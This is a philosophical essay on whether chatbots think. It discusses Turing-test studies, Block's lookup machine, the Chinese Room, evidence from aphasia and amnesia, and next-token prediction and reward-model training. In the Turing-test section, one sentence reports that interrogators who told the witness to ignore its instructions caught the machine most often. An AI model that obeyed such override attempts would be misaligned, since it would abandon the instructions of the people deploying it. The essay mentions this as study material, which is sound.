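| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Every language model except GPT-4o beat the 30% in Turing's forecast. In the follow-up's 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona in 59% of games, Llama with the persona in 56%, and ELIZA in 17%.

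In 479 of the 1,023 five-minute games, the interrogator took the machine for the human and the real person for the machine. People are also mistaken for machines when they aren't competing with one. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) had interrogators talk to a single partner and judge whether it was human. The interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time, so they took a person for a machine in about a third of cases.

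It would be too narrow to say that something thinks if and only if interrogators in the three-party game choose it as the human at least half the time. GPT-4.5 with the persona would count as a thinker. The people who played against it would not, because interrogators chose them only 27% of the time, even though they were reading the questions and working out what to say. The people who played against ELIZA would count, because they won 77% of their games, but whether a person thinks doesn't depend on the opponent. This objection doesn't apply to Turing's own proposal, since he didn't claim that a thinker has to win.

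Winning probably isn't enough either. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the prompt included the persona, although its weights were the same, and advice about slang is unlikely to turn a system that doesn't think into one that does. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude, and interrogators tended to be right when they based their verdict on the witness *not* knowing something.

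Jones and Bergen reply that tricks of style can't fully explain the machine's success, because it has to seem more human than an actual person. But they suggest that the test may measure how humanlike a witness seems rather than how intelligent it is. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old.

Tougher interrogators might make the test better. Rapaport thinks there is no single Turing test, and borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. In Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions were right most often, though few tried this. But a definition that needs good interrogators still has a problem, because what a machine is doing doesn't depend on who questions it.

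### Block's machine

Ned Block made this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and then tried to repair the definition. He noted that the chatbot ELIZA ranks keywords, so it responds to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a reply about fathers rather than about everybody. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. A judge can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like.

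Block therefore removed the judge from the definition. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that we can say what makes a reply sensible without already relying on the idea of intelligence. Intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. The word "capacity" allows the definition to include people who are paralysed or only pretending to be stupid. Block imagined a machine to refute this definition, which is about as good as one based on conversation can get.

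A huge team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It can reply sensibly for the whole hour this way, but it only matches strings, and Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster".

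The list would have far more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is roughly 10^80. Suppose there are 10,000 words to choose from at each point in a conversation. Two words can then form 10^8 sequences, and 500 words, a few minutes of talk, can form (10^4)^500 = 10^2000. Most of these sequences are nonsense, but if only ten words made sense at each point, there would still be 10^500. Block's rough figure for an hour was 10^1500. He also described a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so the number of entries grows only with the interrogator's words. If the interrogator types half of the 500 words, that version needs (10^4)^250 = 10^1000 entries.

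Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. In another of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until you find out that he is copying each one's moves against the other. The machine likewise repeats what other people thought of, so if it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who wrote it down. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, by contrast, could come up with a pun that had never occurred to its programmers. Block thought the lookup machine would be just as unintelligent if its list had come into existence by a cosmic accident instead of being written by people, because its processing would be just as simple.

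Block's conclusion doesn't require a thinker to work the way people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He excluded one way of producing sensible replies, and admitted that he couldn't say exactly what "richness" of processing intelligence requires.

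### What an impossible machine can prove

An obvious objection is that a machine nobody could build proves little. Block answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition was meant to capture what intelligence *is* and so must hold in every possible case. He also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the whole list could fit into a head-sized object.

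Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated the physical limits on how much information a memorising machine could store and how fast it could retrieve it. His later paper, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), put the longest test that such a machine could pass at a few seconds. If he is right, anything that talks sensibly for five minutes is not a memorising machine. That makes conversation very good evidence against lookup, which may be all we need to judge an actual chatbot. It doesn't rescue the definition, though, because conversation can be good evidence of thought without being what thought is.

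Dennett favoured adding the physical limit to the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly *without* a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replied that accepting this change means conceding his point, because the new definition sets a condition on what happens inside the machine.

Block also suggested that a smaller machine, with a modest store of conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as real people, because they misread questions, get bored and ramble. McDermott (2014), in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, insists that the table be exhaustive and not rest on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That seems fair, because we can't tell whether a machine that used the tricks would be thinking until someone says what they are.

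Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, raises a different objection. He accepts that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings. Defending this view requires finding a difference between what the machine says and what a thinking person would say. For example, the machine couldn't discuss this morning's news, but Block pointed out that a castaway couldn't either, despite being able to think.

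### The Chinese Room

Block's complaint was that his machine does too little processing. Searle argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) that running a program is not enough for understanding, however much processing is involved. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters that are good answers to the questions. The people outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program doesn't understand Chinese either, because it does nothing that he doesn't do.

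The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding may belong to the whole, which includes the rulebook and his notes. We don't expect a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rulebook and carry out every step in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

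A defender of the systems reply can say that if Searle memorized the rulebook, his head would contain two systems, one that talks about his life in English and one that answers questions in Chinese. He might correctly write in Chinese that Shanghai is on the coast without knowing what he had written. Searle's response works only if a person must understand whatever a system inside him understands, which is the point in dispute.

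The contents of the rulebook also matter. If it is Block's table, nothing in the room works anything out from the question, and it is hard to see how the whole system could understand anything. If following the rules involves keeping track of who did what in a story and drawing conclusions from it, the systems reply is much more plausible. Block thought that a system could be intelligent even if a little person inside it shuffled all the symbols, depending on whether the causal relations among its states mirrored those among our mental states. Searle would not have accepted this, since he held that simulating thought is not thinking.

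### Whether a language model is a lookup table

Block's objection applies to a language model only if the model stores its answers and looks them up. Every language model is a table in one sense, since it returns fixed probabilities for each sequence of tokens and one could in principle list every possible input with its output. But one could make the same list for a pocket calculator, which plainly calculates its answers.

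Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and takes inputs of 1,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can handle. There are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,700. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it could store only about 10^13 answers even if each took up one bit. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but if there were only ten sensible choices at each position, 10^1,000 would remain. The training text can't have covered them either, because ten trillion tokens contain at most ten trillion passages of that length. Nearly all of the long inputs the model could receive are therefore new to it, and it has to compute answers because it can't store one for each.

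Anna and Ben's seating problem shows how quickly the numbers grow. Eight guests make 28 pairs, and each pair may or may not be on speaking terms, so there are 2^28, or about 268 million, possible patterns of quarrels. That count doesn't include variations in the guests' names or in other requirements, such as seating an aunt near the door.

Millière and Buckner also conclude that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind. They cite studies which found that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

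This refutes the claim that a chatbot only looks up its replies, but it doesn't show that the chatbot thinks. A calculator also computes a new answer when someone multiplies two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. A program could even respond to all 10^4,700 inputs from a table if it looked only at the last two tokens. The table would need 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries, which fit on an ordinary disk, though the program's output would soon make no sense. The storage argument doesn't rule out such a small table, but a chatbot's replies often depend on details that are far apart, which is evidence against one. For example, a remark about two cousins at the start of a long message can change a seating plan at the end. Evidence about what happens inside the model is relevant to the further question of whether its computation is rich enough to be thinking.

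Models memorise some of their training text word for word, as Millière and Buckner note. When a chatbot recites a famous speech, it may be doing something close to lookup, and a reader often can't tell a recited answer from one the model worked out. People also do both. Most adults remember that 7 × 8 is 56 but have to work out 17 × 38. So a model that recited one answer doesn't necessarily recite them all. The storage argument is about the whole range of inputs, so it can't show that the model worked out any particular answer.

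A model might also do something between reciting an answer and working one out, such as blending its answers to the most similar questions in its training. Millière and Buckner describe a sceptical view that models mostly do this, so they succeed on cases close to their training examples but are unreliable on really different ones. Counting the possible inputs can't refute this view, because a new seating problem may differ from earlier ones only in the guests' names and who has quarrelled with whom.

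If Ben suspects that the chatbot adapted its plan from a puzzle on the web, somebody could test this by changing the names and wording, and then the structure. For example, they could add a third table and a rule that no guest may sit between two strangers. If the plans go wrong as soon as the wording changes, Ben is probably right about this puzzle. If they still work when the structure is unlike anything published, copying is a poor explanation, and Ben needs another reason to deny that the chatbot thought, such as that thinking requires experience.

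## People whom proposed definitions of thinking leave out

If Ben accepts that the chatbot didn't copy its seating plan, he may still point out, for example, that it has no body or that its weights will contain nothing about the cousins next week. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the view that language models have minds and call arguments of this kind moves in a "Game of Lacks". The critic names a feature, claims that nothing can think or use language without it, and adds that language models don't have it.

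Cappelen and Dever's main defence is the Anti-Discrimination Response. They argue that before counting a missing feature against a machine, we should check whether every human thinker has it, because any condition on thought or language has to fit the actual range of human capacities and ways of life. For example, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that chatbots lack the shared "form of life" behind mutual understanding and trust among humans. Cappelen and Dever answer that some people can't live as the majority do, or choose not to, but still think and speak. The same check applies to agency, since employees act on goals that others set, and to general intelligence, since few individuals would pass a test that covered everything people can do.

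If even one person thinks without a feature that a critic says thinking requires, the critic's condition is wrong. But this doesn't show that a machine without the feature thinks. A thermostat lacks both language and a body, and finding people who think without one or the other is no evidence that a thermostat thinks.

### Language

If people could think only in language, a chatbot's fluency would be much stronger evidence that it thinks. The best test of whether thought requires language comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, usually from a stroke. In severe cases, they lose most of their grammar and many of their words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews studies in which some people with severe aphasia could still do mathematics, plan, reason about causes and work out what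 someone else believed.

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Both scored at or near chance on several grammar tests and had trouble telling who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". The researchers showed them pairs of number lists and asked them to find the rule that turned one list into the other. For example, the rule that turns 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7 and 6, 8 into 8, 6, 8 could be to copy the last number to the front. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as people without aphasia do. They also solved 25 and 26 of 30 visual pattern puzzles, well above the average for their ages. G.S. could draw a rule, such as reversing the numbers, that he couldn't have explained in a sentence.

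In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) showed drawings to two men with global aphasia, which impairs both speech and comprehension. In one drawing a policeman arrests a criminal, and in another the criminal arrests the policeman. The men judged which scenes were plausible nearly as well as others of their age, but did very badly at matching the same pictures to sentences. The brain's language areas were active in 21 healthy adults during the picture task, so a brain area can take part in a task that people can do without it.

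One of these men also has the initials S.A., and he developed the same illness at the same age as the S.A. in the later study, so the most detailed evidence may come from only three people. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and explain that such severe language loss is rare.

People with aphasia have done worse at reasoning in studies of larger groups. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared 37 stroke patients who had aphasia with 23 who didn't. The patients had to arrange pictures into a story, like a comic strip. Those with aphasia averaged 34.8% and the others 60.8%, and the difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education and the size of the injury. The groups did about equally well at matching faces, which takes little reasoning.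 Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people talk themselves through hard problems.

Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke which damages the language areas often damages nearby areas too, so language and reasoning can decline together without depending on each other. Consistent with this, *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* reports that, of 17 people with global aphasia, some had almost normal scores on non-verbal tests while others had severe impairments. The group results are good evidence that language helps with some reasoning, but they can't show that reasoning requires language if even one person reasons well without it.

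A harder objection to answer is that the best-known patients keep some core language. The two men in the picture study still understood some words, so their results show that people can think without a working grammar, but not that they can think without any words. Both men had also used language for decades before they lost it, and may have needed it to develop the abilities that survived.

Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with almost no language, because they can't hear speech and nobody around them signs. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such children can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Baldo and colleagues describe a woman they call Chelsea, whose hearing loss went untreated until she was 32 and who had no language before then. She did well on several visual and spatial tasks but badly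 on picture stories and other reasoning tests. Growing up without language evidently harmed Chelsea greatly, but she was still thinking when she solved spatial problems.

In *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull objects that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. A defender of this view could say that S.A. still has an inner language but has lost its connection to English. That is possible, but the inner language would then have to work without the brain areas that handle speech, writing and signing. It would also be so unlike English that fluency in English would be weak evidence that a machine had it.

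Fedorenko and colleagues add that language isn't sufficient for thought, because some people with intellectual disabilities or brain injuries speak well but have difficulty reasoning. These people plainly think, so their cases show that good language doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but not that anyone has language without thought.

### Inner speech

Many people experience their thinking as silent talk, and Plato has Socrates describe it that way. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. The first group remembered words less well and found it harder to judge whether words rhymed. The groups did equally well at switching between tasks, although earlier research had linked task switching to silent self-instruction. In a University of Copenhagen announcement (2024), Nedergaard suggested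 that people without an inner voice may have learned other strategies. Some participants tapped their index finger for one type of task and their middle finger for another.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has no inner speech at all. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the differences between the groups but calls it unfounded to conclude that some people have none. A later commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, stresses that having no inner speech is a matter of experience. A faithful description of that experience is therefore especially important, and a questionnaire may not provide one.

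We can reject inner speech as a necessary condition for thinking without settling the dispute. Someone who usually talks to herself may still picture a sofa on its side and see, without using any words, that it will fit through a door. If she does, thinking doesn't always involve inner speech. People with aphasia also provide evidence for this. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* reports that they had great difficulty judging silently whether words rhyme. If that test is reliable, their inner speech was severely impaired.

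### Formal logic

A definition that requires a thinker to apply a rule of logic whatever the rule is about may leave out most educated adults. Most of them fail a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason designed in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break it. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled the results of four early experiments and found that only 5 of 128 participants had chosen correctly.

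People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age and the cards show drinks and ages. The two versions have the same logical form, so these people can reason, but how well they do it depends on the subject. Cappelen and Dever similarly point out that people took Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on biases as a discovery about how the mind works, not as evidence that nobody has one. A weaker condition, that a reasoner must be able to draw some conclusions, is still plausible, because someone who could never draw any would hardly count as reasoning.

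Schooling affects these results too. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed farmers in Soviet Central Asia, many of whom couldn't read. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man answered that he had only seen a black bear and that each place has its own animals. People with even a little schooling usually said "white". Luria concluded that schooling and new kinds of work had changed how people reason, and that people who had neither relied on their own experience.

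Sylvia Scribner, who studied similar answers in Liberia, read them differently. She thought people who gave them were refusing to answer from the premises alone, and found that those who did accept the premises usually drew the right conclusion. One of Luria's farmers said he would believe an old man who had seen a white bear, but that he had never seen one himself and so couldn't say. That is a sensible argument about evidence, though not the one Luria wanted. In 2005, Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris reported that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned more from the stated premises when the interviewer set the problem on another planet, where their own experience couldn't help them. This favours Scribner's reading, though Luria may still have been right that school teaches people to reason from stated premises without prompting.

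### Memory

Cappelen and Dever quote the computer scientist Cal Newport, who gave "no memory of past conversations" as one reason for seeing ChatGPT as an automaton. Some products now keep notes between conversations, but a critic can still object that the model's weights don't change.

In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Molaison was 27, and for the rest of his life he could form almost no lasting memories of new events. His IQ two years later was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Brenda Milner, who studied him for decades, described how he once kept the number 584 in mind for 15 minutes. He remembered the 8, added the three digits to get 17, subtracted 8 to get 9, and split the 9 into 5 and 4. Soon afterwards he had forgotten both the number and the method, but he had obviously been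 thinking. A definition of thinking therefore can't require people to remember later what they thought about.

Molaison could still learn some things. Over three days he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. His case therefore shows that someone can think without forming new memories of events, but it doesn't show that someone could think after losing every ability to learn.

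A critic can say that his thinking depended on the 27 years of ordinary learning he had before the operation. It surely did, and there may be no thinkers who have never learned anything. But a language model has also learned before anyone uses it, if training counts as learning. Someone who says that training doesn't count has to explain why. The reason can't be that real learning comes only from events the learner can remember, because people can learn without such memories. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people who had had damage to the hippocampus, one since birth and the others since childhood. They could hardly recall what they had done that day, but they learned to read and write in ordinary schools and knew many facts.

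### Movement

A stroke in the brainstem can leave someone fully conscious but unable to move or speak, a condition called locked-in syndrome. Most people who have it can still blink or move their eyes up and down. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* by blinking his left eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet.

Some patients can't make any movement on request, even a blink. In 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 people with brain injuries who showed no visible response to spoken instructions. The researchers asked them to imagine something, such as playing tennis, and recorded their brain activity. In 60 of them, the activity changed in step with the instructions. The evidence is indirect, but these changes are hard to explain unless the patients understood the instructions and followed them.

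All of these people had moved about earlier in their lives, and all still had living bodies. Human cases can't refute a condition that every human meets, such as being alive, having a brain or having once been a baby. Someone who thinks thought requires a living body can accept all the findings about paralysis. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether conditions on thought must also allow for imaginary thinkers such as aliens, ghosts and angels. If conditions must allow for such beings, the argument no longer rests on what researchers have found people can do, and critics can dispute whether the beings are possible.

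### Giving reasons

A user may conclude that a chatbot didn't think because it explained poorly how it reached an answer. That standard would leave out one-year-olds, who can't explain their reasoning at all, though a 2018 study suggests that they can reason. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed infants of 12 and 19 months two objects with identical tops, such as a snake and a ball, which then disappeared behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, with only its top showing, and the infants then saw that the snake was still behind the screen. They looked longer if the cup turned out to hold a second snake than if it held the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that the infants had reasoned "snake or ball, not the snake, so the ball".

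Looking times are open to other explanations, and Kean and colleagues note that other studies found children failing simple either-or problems as late as two and a half. But even if infants can't reason logically, there is still a case against requiring stated reasons. Babies under one will pull a cloth towards them to get an out-of-reach toy lying on it, and they can't tell anyone why. S.A. and G.S. couldn't have explained their solutions in sentences either.

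A critic may answer that babies will learn to give reasons, or at least that they belong to a species whose adults can.

### Belonging to a thinking kind

A definition of thinking can describe what belongs to a kind of being, even if some members of that kind lack it. Dogs have four legs, for example, though some have lost one. We say that such a dog is *missing* a leg, but we don't say that about a three-legged stool. On this view, the people described above lack something that belongs to their kind, while a machine without it isn't missing anything. *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, takes such a view of human reason. It holds that the capacity for intellectual understanding is part of human nature whether someone exercises it well or badly, and that a person's worth doesn't depend on skills or achievements.

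Catholic Insight's *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026) argues that passing a test can't make something a person, because people who fail the test are still people. Similarly, a perfect copy of the baseball player Pete Rose's signature isn't his signature, because he didn't write it.

This is a strong reply about worth and personhood, and the evidence about aphasia and amnesia doesn't count against it. It is weaker as an account of thinking. A woman in a coma belongs to a thinking kind, but that doesn't mean she is thinking now. We credit S.A. with thinking because he found 19 rules, not because he is human. He found them without grammar, so grammar isn't what made it possible, even though human beings normally have it.

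A signature is Pete Rose's only if he wrote it, but a calculator that multiplies 17 by 38 really multiplies, whoever built it. If thinking is like a signature, no performance by a machine could amount to thinking, but then we need a reason to believe that thinking depends on its origin in this way. Block's Martians, whose minds work very differently from ours but who write for our journals, suggest that thinking doesn't depend on being human. A defender can reply that the Martians also have a rational nature. To apply that reply to machines, she has to explain how to tell whether something has a rational nature without looking at what it can do.

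### Many lacks at once

Each of the people above lacks one or two things and has almost everything else. Molaison couldn't remember new events, but he could speak, see, move and recall his childhood. A chatbot may lack a body, senses, lasting memories, feelings and a childhood all at once. People may be able to think without any one of these, but that doesn't mean something could think without all of them. People also compensate for what they lack, as G.S. did by drawing, and something that lacks a great deal has fewer ways to compensate.

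This reply works against anyone who argues that a thinker can lack all of these features because it can lack any one of them. Suppose a definition lists ten features and requires any six. It includes a person who lacks three of them and excludes a machine that has only four. A person who lacks only one feature can't be a counterexample to such a definition, so we have to compare it with everything a thinker can and can't do.

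Infants are a good test for a definition of thinking. A one-year-old has little or no language, can't state reasons or solve Wason's puzzle, and probably has no inner speech, so a definition that includes infants can't require any of these. A chatbot can produce language, state reasons and solve many logic puzzles, but it has no body and forms no lasting memories in its weights. Someone who says the infant thinks and the chatbot doesn't has to give more weight to the features that infants have. That may be right, perhaps because moving and perceiving connect thoughts to the world, but it needs an argument beyond a list of what the chatbot lacks.

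The student blogger jacktlab raises the same difficulty in *If AI isn't "thinking," neither is your little brother* by imagining a child who loses one sense after another, then the ability to learn new skills. At some point the child would no longer be able to think, but it is hard to say where that line falls. The blogger concludes that we shouldn't be confident about which side of that line language models fall on either. That is fair, but it is equally a reason to be cautious about saying that they do think.

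### The objection to using disabled people as test cases

Disability scholars have criticised philosophers for using disabled people as examples in arguments about something else. Licia Carlson has argued that people with intellectual disabilities often appear in philosophy as "marginal cases", used to settle questions such as how we should treat animals. Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, objected when Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan compared people like her daughter with animals. She found the comparisons demeaning and thought the philosophers knew too little about the people they described. The same complaint applies to arguments about chatbots. Even a well-meant comparison can suggest that it is an open question whether a man with aphasia thinks, or that he is like a chatbot.

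Defenders of the Anti-Discrimination Response can reply that they start from the fact that these people think and reject any definition that implies otherwise. This answers the charge of treating these people's minds as open to doubt, but not the complaint about using these people for another purpose. It also doesn't prevent careless descriptions, such as "People with aphasia can't use language." Most people with aphasia can use language, and many can hold a conversation.

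Examples of disabled people are often unnecessary in arguments about machines. Wason's participants and babies are examples of people without impairments. A sedated patient may chat sensibly with her dentist and remember none of it the next day, which shows as clearly as Molaison's case that thinking doesn't require forming lasting memories.

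## The claim that a language model only predicts the next token

Other critics argue that a chatbot can't be thinking, however good its answers look, because it only predicts the next token. Cappelen and Dever collect several such remarks, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's description of large language models as "little more than autocomplete on steroids". To judge this argument, we need to know what the prediction involves and what "only" rules out.

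### How prediction works

Suppose a model receives the text "A person who studies the stars is" and gives "an" a probability of 0.80, "a" 0.15 and all the other tokens together 0.05. (I have made up these numbers.)

In pretraining, the text already contains the next token. The loss is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is "an", which the model gave a probability of 0.80, the loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If it is "a", which had a probability of 0.15, the loss is about 1.90, and if it is a token with a probability of only 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

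When someone uses the finished model, there is no correct next token to compare with. The software usually picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would pick "an" in about 80 runs out of 100. This is one reason why the same question can get different replies. If "astronomer" has a probability of 0.95 once "an" is in the text, the probability of getting "an astronomer" is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the subject, starts from the general rule:

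P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The chain rule of probability expresses the probability of a text as a product in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The rule holds for any probability distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts that people write, so producing text one token at a time doesn't limit what kind of text can be produced. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) states that repeated next-token prediction is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document.

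The rule also means that the right probability for a token depends on what is likely to come later. "An" should have a probability of 0.80 because "an astronomer" has a probability of 0.76 and "an astrophysicist" has a probability of 0.04. Something similar is true of longer passages. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* shows, under formal assumptions, that if a test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, then the model's loss on single tokens can still be reduced. Such a test might detect that the murderer's name keeps changing in a model's otherwise fluent detective stories. So the training penalises some faults that appear only over many tokens, though this doesn't guarantee that any actual model is free of them.

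### What the slogan can mean

"It only predicts the next token" can be a claim about the form of a model's output, about its training, or about what happens inside it. People who use the slogan to deny that models think need to show that it is true of what happens inside the model, but their evidence is usually about the output or the training.

The claim about output is true of every language model of this kind, but it is not very informative. Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated his book one letter at a time, and nobody concludes that he thought only one letter ahead. The claim is also true of a phone keyboard that suggests "you" after "thank", so it can't explain why a chatbot can plan the seating for a wedding and the keyboard can't.

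The claim that language models are trained only to predict the next token is true of base models but incomplete for modern chatbots. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, points out that engineers trained GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 only to predict text, but train today's models to complete tasks as well. Engineers often use people's rankings of replies to train a second network, the reward model, to score replies as people would. They then adjust the language model's weights so that its replies score higher. The reward model scores the whole reply, which doesn't have to match any existing text. Engineers can also reward a model for solving a maths problem correctly or writing code that passes a test.

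Many versions of this training also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a joke has two possible endings, and the base model gives the one with a swear word a probability of 0.9 and the clean one 0.1. If the clean ending's higher reward multiplies its relative weight by 36, the weights become 0.9 and 3.6, so the clean ending now has a probability of 3.6 ÷ 4.5 = 0.8. The model no longer simply predicts how people finish the joke, but its old predictions still affect the result.

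Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a model is still a predictor after this kind of training, but that we are now asking it which words are likely to come next and would also please the raters. One can also treat the model as if it were a base model trained on a large extra collection of approved replies. This is mathematically valid, but nobody wrote most of those replies, so the model isn't predicting them in the way it predicted a newspaper article. "Predicting" now means only that the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which is the same claim about output as before.

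*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) argues that the later training changes what a model is. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer developed it for that use, adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have reformulated the basic product for lubricating, so the paper still counts it as just a water displacer. A chatbot is like Play-Doh because engineers have optimised it for answering questions and giving advice.

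This is a good argument against the word "only", but it concerns what chatbots are for, which doesn't settle whether they think. A talking lift, for example, is for telling passengers which floor they have reached, but it doesn't think.

### The deflationary case

In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without any reference to meaning. They argued that its training didn't involve sharing thoughts with a listener. Its text therefore doesn't express an intention to communicate, or rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind. In their view, readers find the text meaningful because they are used to text that people wrote.

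Bender and Alexander Koller had illustrated the problem a year earlier with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts answering one person in the other's place. It does well at small talk. Then a bear attacks the person it is writing to, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

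A current chatbot would probably give sensible advice to the islander facing the bear. Bender and Koller could reply that the chatbot's training text contains plenty about bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had heard only small talk. But then the octopus may have failed either because it had too little text or because text can never convey meaning, and we can't tell which from the story.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber note that being a stochastic parrot is different from being a next-token predictor. A system could predict tokens by using their meaning, and real parrots copy sounds without predicting words. Even *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which finds little reason to believe chatbots that claim to be conscious, says that current models are surely more than stochastic parrots. In their paper on deflationism, Grzankowski and colleagues dispute the argument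 from training. A model that learns to predict what people write may learn to represent what they intend, and learning to please human raters could also lead it to represent what people want. The training method alone doesn't rule this out, so researchers would have to investigate whether models have learned it.

Shanahan's argument is about belief. He writes that when we give a model the text "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. The answer is "Neil Armstrong". For "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", it is "the Shire". The first answer is true of the real world and the second only of a novel, but the model produces both in the same way. Shanahan adds that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", though the completed phrase doesn't state a fact. Knowing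 that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" therefore differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

This is a strong point about what a probability for a word means, but it doesn't settle how the model arrives at that probability. Shanahan also claimed that a model's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the model has nothing outside its text to check the sentence against. However, the website for *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical transcript in which a physics professor answers a new question. A system that reliably predicted such answers would have to work out the physics, or something equivalent, since it couldn't have memorised them. This argument applies only if a system does predict them reliably, and a model can have a low average loss and still get the hard questions wrong.

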